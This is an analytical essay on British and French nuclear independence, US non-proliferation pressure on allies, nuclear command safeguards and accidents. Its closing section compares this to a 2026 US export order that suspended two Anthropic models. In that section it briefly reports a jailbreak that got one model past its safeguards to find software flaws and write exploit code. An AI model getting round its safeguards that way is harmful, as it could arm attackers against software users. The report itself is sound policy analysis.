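The submarines would serve the alliance unless the British government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake", a decision it could make without American consent. This let Kennedy present the force as part of NATO and Macmillan present it as independent. Neustadt wrote that Macmillan had preserved the "precious symbolism" of independence, but the clause also had practical effects. British planners kept a national list of targets alongside NATO's, for use if the United States held back. The list had shrunk from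 40 Soviet cities to 15 by 1962 and later fell to between seven and ten.

So the 1961 directive failed on its main point. Washington had meant to let the British force end when its bombers went out of service, but instead supplied a weapon that kept the force going for decades. In return it got joint planning, which was one of the things McNamara had wanted from central control, but no veto.

### Why de Gaulle refused

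Kennedy offered France Polaris on the same terms. His advisers hoped this would bring de Gaulle back into closer cooperation with NATO and perhaps into joint planning of targets. De Gaulle rejected the offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963, where he also vetoed Britain's application to join the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union.

One reason was that France had no submarine to put the missiles in and no warhead that would fit them. Neustadt thought that offering France the "same" terms as Britain was insulting, because Britain could build both and the missiles were therefore worth much less to France. An equivalent offer would have included help with warheads and submarines, but Washington had avoided the French programme for so long that nobody at Nassau knew what help France needed. According to one of Kennedy's aides, the president wanted to start a negotiation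 and had not ruled out such help later, but de Gaulle could not have known that from the offer he received.

He also objected to the escape clause. In theory, he said, France could take its weapons back in an emergency. But a multilateral force depends on a web of communications and obligations, and withdrawing one part during the "atomic apocalypse" might paralyse the force just when it had to act. A right to withdraw is worth little if the equipment and staff work only as part of the larger force.

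Britain partly answered this objection by building what it needed to fire alone. A submarine with a British crew, a British chain of command and its own target list is already largely separate from allied forces. The objection is much stronger against ships with mixed crews, where a French president would have had to separate French sailors from German and Italian ones in the middle of a nuclear war.

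A better American offer might not have changed de Gaulle's answer. In 1958 he had proposed that France, Britain and the United States jointly decide on world security and, where necessary, the use of nuclear weapons. Washington refused, and de Gaulle announced an independent force in November 1959. By 1963 he wanted a force of France's own. Kennedy believed that American help would not win de Gaulle over to American purposes and would only strengthen him in pursuing his own. Much of the Pentagon disagreed, arguing that help would make the French force cheaper and leave France more money for conventional troops, which McNamara wanted from the Europeans. The State Department remained opposed to helping, mostly because of Germany.

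*Reflections on the January Debacle* (1963), an American policy paper of that month published by History in Pieces, admitted that the West had had ample warning of de Gaulle's wishes, but nobody had expected him to act on them so brazenly. Macmillan had also misjudged him, saying at Nassau that a Polaris deal would have "frankly, absolutely none" of the effect the Americans feared on the Common Market talks. De Gaulle might well have vetoed British entry anyway, but the deal gave him a good example of Britain putting its ties to America first.

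The Spectator's *Little Europe, What Now?* drew two lessons for Europeans from the affair. A country might be better off with its own backward programme than with a system supplied by America, and intransigence worked better than compromise with Kennedy. The second is a bit unfair, since Macmillan compromised and got a better missile than France did, sooner and more cheaply. The first has proved sound. France paid much more, but no American cancellation could threaten its force.

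### The fleet with mixed crews

Kennedy's remaining hope was the Multilateral Force, which in its final form would have 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with each ship's crew drawn from several NATO countries. The allies would own the ships together but could fire the missiles only with American consent. The scheme was meant to give West Germany and Italy a share in nuclear weapons without giving either a bomb of its own, and perhaps to absorb the British and French forces in time. According to an American memorandum that Hoell quotes from Neustadt's report, progress on the joint fleet would suggest to the Germans and Italians that the British and French Polaris forces might eventually end.

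The US Navy ran a destroyer with sailors from several allied countries in 1964 and 1965, and the mixed crew worked well enough, but the American veto over firing was a problem. As long as Washington kept it, the Europeans would be paying for a fleet that could do nothing the American submarines couldn't already do. If Washington ever gave it up, Germany might gain the control over nuclear weapons that most of its neighbours feared. Giving every member a veto would have made things worse. If fifteen governments each had a 90% chance of agreeing to fire, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 21% (0.9 to the power of 15). Macmillan had seen the problem at Nassau, where he doubted that Germany would be content to supply one of fifteen sailors.

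Few governments wanted the fleet for its own sake. West Germany was the only large ally that supported it strongly. France was hostile, and Britain had promised its best endeavours but had little enthusiasm. In late 1964 Harold Wilson's new Labour government proposed a different joint force, based largely on existing British and American weapons, which gave the doubters another reason to wait. The Soviet Union objected to anything that might bring Germans closer to nuclear weapons, and a treaty against the spread of those weapons needed Soviet agreement.

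The American government was divided too. The New York Review of Books describes a bureaucratic war between State Department officials, whom their opponents called "the theologians", and "realists" on the National Security Council staff, while President Johnson paid little attention in early 1964. When Johnson looked closely that December, he told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and the project was abandoned over the next two years. NATO's nuclear planning group instead gave Germany a part in nuclear consultations. This cost less than a fleet and turned out to be enough for the German government, although perhaps only because the fleet was no longer on offer.

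### From opposition to praise

American opposition to the French force grew before it eased. In 1964 the Johnson administration told officials to block exports that would help France build nuclear delivery systems, and in 1966 it held up the sale of powerful American computers that French weapon designers wanted. The restrictions inconvenienced France, which started a state programme to build up its own computer industry, but they did not stop it from testing a hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

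The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, gave both forces a legal standing. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Britain and France qualified, along with the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Every other country that joined had to promise not to build a bomb. France did not join until 1992, although Hoell notes that it complied from the start.

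President Nixon went further and helped the French in secret. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had argued in 1963 for several centres of decision coordinated politically. From the early 1970s American experts advised France on missiles and later on warheads, according to the political scientist Richard Ullman, who revealed the programme in 1989. American law limited what the experts could disclose about warhead design, so they used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described what they intended to do and the Americans indicated whether the approach was wrong. Kennedy had refused to give such help even when he was trying to win de Gaulle over.

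The public change came in June 1974, when NATO's members declared in Ottawa that the British and French forces could play "a deterrent role of their own" and strengthened the deterrence of the whole alliance. This was nearly the opposite of what McNamara had told the alliance twelve years earlier. At the 2016 Warsaw summit, NATO explicitly adopted the second-centre argument, praising the "separate centres of decision-making" for complicating an enemy's calculations.

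These declarations reflected changed circumstances and should not be read as a finding that McNamara had been mistaken. By 1974 both forces were permanent and de Gaulle was dead, so Washington lost nothing by praising them and would have achieved little by objecting. The Soviet Union had also built an arsenal to match the American one, which made the American promise to fight a nuclear war for Europe harder to believe and extra European forces more useful. According to Hoell, the United States warmed to independent forces once Britain and France had shown they could build them. That change of policy is little help in judging whether the forces made anyone safer.

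### The debate since 2025

In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France stated that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries. They also set up a joint steering group for nuclear policy. In 1962, Rusk's letter had warned of a Franco-British deterrent. The declaration falls well short of creating one, because each government still decides alone whether to fire, but the two now plan for the possibility of deciding together.

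In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced what he called forward deterrence. France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the size of its stockpile. Germany, Poland and several other European countries could take part in French nuclear exercises, and French nuclear-capable aircraft could deploy temporarily on allied territory. Only the French president would decide whether to use the weapons. France is thus offering its neighbours something like the American arrangement of the 1960s, with consultation and a visible presence but no share in that decision. A Polish or German government may ask whether a French president would risk Paris to defend Warsaw or Berlin, just as de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether he would risk New York to defend Paris.

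In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied pilots would carry American bombs that they could use only with American permission. At the same time, worry about relying on the United States has revived calls for a missile that Britain can make and maintain itself. That would be very expensive, and it would undo the bargain that Macmillan struck at Nassau. Dependence on the United States may also weaken the British force as a deterrent. According to a 2025 RAND Europe study that Hoell cites, some Russian strategists dismiss the force as an appendage of the American one, though others have more recently concluded that they underestimated it.

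In South Korea the debate is about whether to have a bomb at all. Polls regularly find that around 70% or more of South Koreans support having one. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States agreed to regular consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, including a visit by a missile submarine. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has opposed a South Korean bomb. Later that year the United States agreed to support his plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which would carry conventional weapons. The United States is still making concessions in return for South Korean restraint, and they seem to be growing.

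### Where American opposition worked

West Germany worried Washington more than any other ally. Adenauer promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, but left himself ways around the promise, and in 1957 his defence minister began secret talks with France and Italy about building weapons together. De Gaulle ended the talks when he returned to power in 1958. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that American coercion kept West Germany non-nuclear after that. In his account, a patron can stop an ally's nuclear programme by threatening to withdraw its protection, if the ally depends on that protection and believes the threat. West Germany met both conditions, since it had a long border with the Soviet bloc and relied on hundreds of thousands of American troops.

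Gerzhoy explains persuasively why Bonn was vulnerable to pressure, but it is less clear that pressure decided the outcome. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, which gave him his own reason to sign. The Christian Democrats, who had governed before him, included strong opponents of the treaty, so a different election result might at least have delayed the signature.

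South Korea is a clearer case of coercion. Its president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme partly because Nixon had withdrawn about 20,000 American troops in 1971. Park arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials, from used reactor fuel. American officials told him in 1975 that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship, and they linked it to American loans for a civilian reactor. South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976, and the threat of losing the rest of American protection helped to stop the weapons programme.

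Taiwan tried more than once to develop nuclear weapons. American pressure in the 1970s shut down its work on extracting plutonium, but parts of the programme continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then demanded that Taiwan close its largest research reactor and end the programme, and Taiwan complied. By then the United States no longer had a formal defence treaty with Taiwan, but it was still the island's main arms supplier and the only country likely to defend it. The policy also depended on good information, since without Chang, Washington might have learned of the work too late.

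The historian Francis Gavin, also writing in 2015, sees cases like these as part of one long American effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons among allies as well as enemies. The tools he lists include treaties, security guarantees, arms sales, sanctions and threats of abandonment. On this view, the United States promised to defend its allies partly to keep them from building bombs, and its acceptance of the British and French nuclear forces was an exception.

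The number of nuclear powers fits that view reasonably well. In March 1963, when there were four, Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, including India, which called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. Israel had almost certainly built weapons without an acknowledged test, which makes seven. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

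Kennedy's number was a warning about what might happen if nobody acted, so the gap between 15 and seven doesn't prove that he was wrong. It also doesn't prove that American policy kept the number down, since bombs were expensive and many governments that could have built one, such as Sweden's, faced strong opposition at home. American pressure also failed with some friendly states. Kennedy pushed hard for inspections of Israel's reactor at Dimona, but the inspectors saw only what Israel wanted them to see.

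### What separated success from failure

The five allies differed in ways that help explain the results.

| Ally | Nuclear capability when Washington pushed | Dependence on the United States | Domestic politics | What Washington offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1962 | Tested bombs, bombers in service | High for its next missile | The prime minister might fall without a deal | Skybolt, Hound Dog, then Polaris | Kept its force and assigned it to NATO |
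| France, 1961–63 | Tested bombs, bombers on the way | Low for its weapons | A strong president had staked his policy on independence | Polaris without warheads or submarines | Refused and built its own |
| West Germany, 1960s | No weapons programme at home | Very high | Parties divided; a new government wanted the treaty | Continued protection and a seat in nuclear planning | Signed the treaty in 1969 |
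| South Korea, 1970s | Early research and a contract for a plutonium plant | Very high | One ruler could reverse course quietly | Continued protection and reactor loans | Cancelled the plant |
| Taiwan, 1970s–1988 | Research reactor and some plutonium work | Very high | Secret programme with no public constituency | Continued arms supply and civilian nuclear cooperation | Ended the programme |

Whether an ally already had a bomb fits the record best. Washington failed with the two allies that had tested one and succeeded with the three that had not. There is good reason to expect this, since a government that gives up a working bomb loses a weapon, an industry and a source of prestige, whereas abandoning a research programme means losing an option that most voters have never heard of. The patron also has less to gain from pressing an ally that has the bomb, because the ally would keep the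 knowledge even if it gave up the weapons. But Britain and France differed from the other three in several other ways, including their victory in the Second World War and their permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and five cases are too few to separate these causes.

Dependence on the United States mattered, but Britain shows that it was not enough to make an ally give up its nuclear force. In December 1962 Britain had no replacement for Skybolt that it could build in time. Kennedy could have ended the British deterrent, or at least left a long gap in it, by doing nothing, but he wanted other things from Britain. Dependence gives a patron power over an ally only to the extent that the patron would accept the damage from using it. The threat to leave South Korea was credible partly because Nixon had just withdrawn a division, while a threat to break with Macmillan would not have been,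 because officials in Washington knew how much they would lose without him.

American offers persuaded allies to forgo their own nuclear weapons when they met the need the weapons were meant to serve. West Germany wanted protection and a say in nuclear policy, and it got both without a bomb. In South Korea, Park wanted protection from the North, and American troops provided more of it than a few crude bombs would have. De Gaulle wanted to be able to use nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, so no offer that kept an American veto could satisfy him. The British wanted that same control over an American missile, and Kennedy agreed after three days of talks at Nassau.

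## How was nuclear control enforced, and did more nuclear powers mean more accidents?

While McNamara was warning allies against having their own nuclear forces, the United States had only weak control over the weapons it kept in Europe. According to Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons*, a congressional committee discovered in 1960 that their only protection against theft or misuse was a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Some of the bombs were for allied aircraft ready to take off at short notice.

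Every nuclear power faces what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem. Its weapons must always work when the lawful authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. Narang (2020) calls these requirements positive and negative control. Most measures that help with one hurt the other. If a government spreads its weapons out and lets officers fire them without asking, an enemy will struggle to disable them all in a surprise attack. If it locks them in a few guarded stores and keeps the codes in the capital, they are hard to misuse, but one strike on the capital might leave nobody able to fire them.

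According to Tertrais, governments have tended to favour "always". In the 1950s both the United States and Britain authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. American air defence commanders could fire theirs in combat without the president's specific approval. Most of the aircraft that carried these weapons had one seat, so no one else was aboard to check the pilot.

### Two keys on one missile

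In 1958 the United States agreed to station 60 Thor missiles in England, each with a warhead of 1.44 megatons, about a hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. British crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe a dual-key system in which each government sent orders to the launch site down its own chain of command. The British officer's key started the launch, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its order.

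Some invented numbers can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of a second key. Suppose each key holder consents 5% of the time when he should refuse and fails to act 5% of the time when he should act, and that the two holders make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Wrongful use | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two holders, both must act | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75% |
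| Two holders, either can act | 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

Adding a second key cuts the chance of wrongful use by a factor of twenty but nearly doubles the chance that the missile isn't launched when it should be. The arithmetic would be the same for an AI system that needed two governments' consent. The last row describes two independent national forces, such as the American and French ones.

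A second key helps much less if the two keys are not independent, and on the Thor missiles they were not at first. In 1960 a British launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a missile. Engineers then corrected the fault in all the Thors. Britain later learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles at the same time. If a shared fault of this kind turned both keys in 1% of cases, wrongful use in the example would rise from 0.25% to about 1.25%, and most of the risk would come from the fault.

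The British veto was also stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in a launch, so a British crew might have found a way round him, but he could hardly have launched a missile without them. Another launch officer told Twigge and Scott that devising ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", though the aim seems to have been to find weaknesses rather than exploit them. Twigge and Scott found no sign that any crew ever considered firing without authority.

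The always/never problem also affected where to keep the warheads. The first plan was to store them away from the missiles until a crisis. A Thor would then have needed 57 hours to get ready if its warhead was at the American base at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, it needed 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the planners chose to fit the warheads permanently, despite a small risk from lightning and a legal difficulty. American law required American custody of the warheads, and an adviser told the secretary of state that it was hard to see how a warhead attached to an ally's missile met that requirement when the only real control was one of two keys.

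The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 tested the command system above the launch sites. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles, had practical control of the country's strategic weapons and authority to attack the Soviet Union in some circumstances. He recalled that he kept trying to reach the Air Ministry and the American bomber command and that nobody answered. One of his senior staff officers remembered continuous contact, so the facts are uncertain. If Cross was right, he decided largely for himself how ready Britain's strategic weapons should be during the crisis.

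### Locks that needed a code

The US government wanted a safeguard that did not depend on an American officer standing next to the weapon. On 6 June 1962, ten days before McNamara's speech in Ann Arbor, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. A PAL is a lock built into a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code from higher authority. According to National Security Archive material, two of the motives were fear of "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and of "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

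The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the advice that Kennedy received from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

- stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirement of American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
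- make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it

He thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. It could not fully prevent captors from using a weapon, because with enough time they might get round the lock. Full protection against captors would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it, which nobody had yet developed.

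Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Some older bombs would have a simple combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and there was not yet a good solution for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon. The programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner did not expect the locks to make the weapons less reliable mechanically, but a weapon would be useless if its code failed to arrive. He suggested that headquarters could release the codes to the American officers on site in an emergency, which would restore the earlier readiness and risk.

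A PAL therefore centralises control only if the people at the top keep the codes. American practice was uneven for decades, even though American officials had argued more strongly for central control than those of any other government. Until 1977 the air force reportedly used launch procedures for its long-range missiles that bypassed the normal codes. About half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s. Until the early 1990s, the captains of American missile submarines could technically launch without any outside input.

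PALs gave Washington firmer control over the weapons it kept for West German, Italian and Turkish forces, but no control over the weapons that Britain and France built for themselves. Kennedy failed to get this second kind of control at Nassau.

### Why Britain did without them

Britain's last air-dropped nuclear bomb, the WE-177, stayed in service until 1998 without a code lock. Crews armed it by turning something like a bicycle-lock key, as the BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007. The Royal Navy had resisted code locks in the 1960s because it objected to the suggestion that senior officers might defy their orders. There is no record of anyone misusing one of these bombs. But the key kept out only people who couldn't get hold of it, so security depended mainly on guards, procedures and the character of the crews.

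The lack of PALs on British missile submarines has a better justification. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that Britain is so small that one massive attack could destroy its government and the means of sending a launch order. Each prime minister therefore writes each submarine's captain a letter with instructions for that case. The captain may open it only after a long series of checks. If launching required a code held only in London, the letter would be useless, so each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. Gower used to be responsible for this system at the Ministry of Defence, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

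Britain relies on other checks against misuse. Two people handle a launch order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister, and two officers other than the captain authenticate it on board. Since 1994 the missiles have had no targets set in peacetime, and they are now at several days' notice to fire. The delay also helps prevent accidents by leaving more time to notice a mistake. A small country that could lose everything in one strike had reason to choose differently from the United States. Requiring every ally to use American-style locks would have defeated much of Britain's purpose in having the force.

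### Would new nuclear powers be careful?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument for optimism in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He preferred gradual spread to either no spread or rapid spread. He reasoned that a government could lose its whole country in a war between nuclear powers, so even an ambitious or frightened leader would be careful. He also claimed that nuclear weapons make weak states especially cautious, and that the governments with the least political control at home are the least likely to start a nuclear programme (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). He thought that if deterrence failed, both sides would probably stop after a few warheads had been used (*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest).

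Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, replied that leaders do not handle nuclear weapons themselves. Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* explains that pessimists start from the premise that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons. Even if every president and prime minister is rational, an air force may want its bombers ready to fly at once, a laboratory may hide a fault to protect its budget, and secrecy may keep outsiders from noticing either. He expected new nuclear powers to be less safe than the old ones because some could not afford modern safety features, some had powerful militaries, and many would feel pressure to keep their weapons on high alert.

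Sagan's argument draws on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* to explain disasters such as the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He held that serious accidents are bound to happen now and then in a system with two features. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

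An incident during the Cuban missile crisis fits the theory well. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear for an intruder and raised the alarm, which set off sirens across the region. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, a faulty alarm system gave the signal for war, and pilots rushed to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. The guard did his job, but a measure against sabotage nearly put armed nuclear weapons in the air during a crisis.

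Waltz and Sagan were partly answering different questions. Waltz asked whether a government would choose nuclear war, and Sagan asked what might happen even if no government chose it. A new nuclear power could become more cautious in its diplomacy and still have more accidents. Arms Control Wonk called the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a good point about the stakes, but it doesn't make a disaster more likely.

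Sagan and Waltz were each wrong about something that was easy to check. Tertrais notes that India and Pakistan have not, as far as anyone knows, kept their weapons on the high alert that Sagan expected. A state with a few dozen warheads in storage has a simpler and slower system than the American one of the 1960s, which in Perrow's terms should make it safer. Waltz's claim about unstable governments has held up less well than Sagan's about alert levels. Tertrais finds that political crises affected the security or control of nuclear weapons in four of nine states that built them (China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union).

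Researchers have done little to settle the question since the 1990s. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, found that scholars have explained why states build nuclear weapons much better than how they manage them afterwards. In another essay, Arceneaux argues that delegating the power to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes escalation more likely. This suggests that a country's command arrangements may matter more than whether it is a new or an old nuclear power.

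### The bomb in the Sahara

The French nuclear test of 25 April 1961 is the usual example of a nuclear device that rebels nearly captured. On the night of 21 April, French generals who opposed independence for Algeria seized Algiers. About 1,000 miles to the south, at Reggan in the Sahara, scientists were preparing France's fourth test. In the version that Donald Brennan published in 1968, the French set the device off early to keep it from the rebels. As Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) recounts, people retold and added to this story for decades, until Tertrais went back to the memoirs, interviews and official information.

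President de Gaulle brought the test forward. General Maurice Challe, one of the rebel leaders, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him to hold back the bomb and "keep it for us". Thiry knew Challe well and hesitated for about a day. Some of the soldiers at the base openly sympathised with the coup. The technical director sent out a heavily guarded but empty convoy, while an engineer drove the nuclear part of the device across the desert to the test tower in his own Citroën 2CV. Thiry's team fired the device at 6:05 a.m., despite sandy winds that would normally have delayed the test. Nobody at Reggan knew that the rebel generals had given up about four hours earlier. The yield was around one kiloton, far below the planned 6 to 18.

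Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk. The rebels had no plan to capture it, and they could not easily have used it as a weapon, because the mechanism that assembled it was fixed in the test tower. De Gaulle seems to have wanted mostly to show who governed France.

This is convincing about what the rebels could have done that week, but less reassuring about French control. For a day, custody of the device depended on which side one general would take. Tertrais himself points out that the rebels' best option was to wait, since a successful coup would have given them command of the base without a fight. The episode supports Sagan's view that military loyalties matter, although the rebels' lack of interest in the bomb kept the danger small. It also happened before France had an operational force, but early control of that force was rudimentary too, since de Gaulle reportedly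 thought his commanders would recognise his voice.

### A collision and a stray missile

In February 2009 the British submarine *Vanguard* and the French submarine *Le Triomphant*, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided at low speed in the Atlantic. The French navy first announced that its submarine had hit something underwater, probably a container. Both submarines returned to port, and neither government reported injuries or a radiation leak.

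Of the cases here, this collision is the most direct evidence against separate commands, because the separation was one of its causes. Each navy hid its patrol area from the other, and each boat was too quiet for the other to hear. A single command would have known where both were. But two governments can also prevent such a collision without one, by agreeing to keep to different parts of the ocean while each keeps its own orders and weapons. The French defence minister, Hervé Morin, raised that possibility soon after the collision. They would have to give up some secrecy, which matters a good deal to a country with only one submarine on patrol.

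In March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a cruise missile during maintenance. It flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, a rival nuclear power, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and killed nobody. India acknowledged the mistake two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure.

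Most analysts identified the missile as a BrahMos, which is not a confirmed part of India's nuclear force, so this was not strictly a nuclear accident, but it still bears on the debate between Sagan and Waltz. Sagan would expect an organisation to break its own rules and then be slow to tell a neighbour that urgently needed to know. Pakistan tracked the missile, held its fire and complained afterwards, which is roughly the caution Waltz would expect. A launch during a crisis would have been a much harder test of that caution.

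### American accidents and the problem of counting

The United States had the most alarming known accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and went through several of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at the Sandia laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

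In January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed near the American base at Thule, in Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber had been circling to watch the early-warning radar at Thule, so that commanders could tell a broken radar from a Soviet attack. This safeguard too created a new way for the system to fail. Sagan noticed that if the bomber had crashed onto the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, and the accident would have looked like the start of a war.

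In 1968 an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, whose public policy was to keep nuclear weapons off its territory in peacetime. Two years earlier, American bombs had contaminated farmland around Palomares, in Spain. Although command was centralised in Washington, accidents also happened in allied countries, which lived with the results but had no control over the weapons.

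The Pentagon has published a list of 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. No other country has a comparable public record. The United States had far more weapons than any ally, and for much of the 1960s it kept some of them in the air around the clock, so it would probably have had the most accidents even if it had been the most careful owner.

Tertrais's list of 27 lapses in security and control, which excludes accidents to the weapons themselves, allows a rough comparison between countries. Eleven entries concern American weapons, leaders or warning systems, and eight concern the Soviet Union or its successor states. China and Pakistan have three each, France has two and Britain has none. The two biggest nuclear powers therefore had many more lapses per country than the rest. But they owned well over nine-tenths of the world's warheads, so the smaller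 powers had more lapses per warhead. Neither rate is reliable, because Tertrais picked egregious cases for a book about political crises.

For a decision about one more nuclear power, the total risk matters more than either rate. Even a well-run British force adds to the risk from the American one unless the United States gives up weapons in exchange, which it did not do when Britain and France built theirs. The added risk might be small, and deterrence might make it worth taking.

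Nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, cites the long period without nuclear use as part of a case against alarmism, noting that eight more states have built the bomb since 1945. The record supports that case, but it can't rule out a worrying level of risk in Britain and France. Britain has had operational weapons since 1955 and France since 1964, a combined total of about 133 years. If each had faced a 1% chance every year of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 26% chance of neither having one so far (0.99 to the power of 133). Even at 2% a year, the chance would be nearly 7%.

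Secrecy makes the allied record harder to judge than the American one. According to the Nautilus Institute's *France*, French writing on the subject has come mostly from officials and from experts at institutes that depend on state and industry money. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, an article on how France has remembered the Cuban missile crisis, finds that some sources of overconfidence about controlling nuclear crises are particularly acute there. Americans know about Goldsboro in such detail because Jones's report eventually became public. A French or British engineer may have written a similar report that is still secret.

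## Why do allied governments want frontier AI of their own, and how far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The American nuclear promise that de Gaulle doubted was never tested, but governments that rely on American AI have already seen the supply stop. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The department lifted the order after 18 days, but by then politicians across Europe were citing it as proof that they needed frontier AI of their own.

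### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

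Fable and Mythos were versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defending computer networks. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and got Fable to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

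The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own less capable Haiku 4.5. It also said that federal testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the fix. If so, it is hard to see why the government treated the matter as an emergency, but this is Anthropic's account of the testers' views.

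The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, used an "is informed" notice. This lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis odd. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to nationals of every country. It also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

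It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Foreign users receive Fable's answers but never its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival might train its own model on those answers, a technique known as distillation, so that access gradually gives the technology away. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but no ally could have relied on the courts, because the order took effect at once and the department withdrew it a week after the suit began.

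The department restored Mythos to American users first, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again on 26 June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian site, adds that the official letter warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed.

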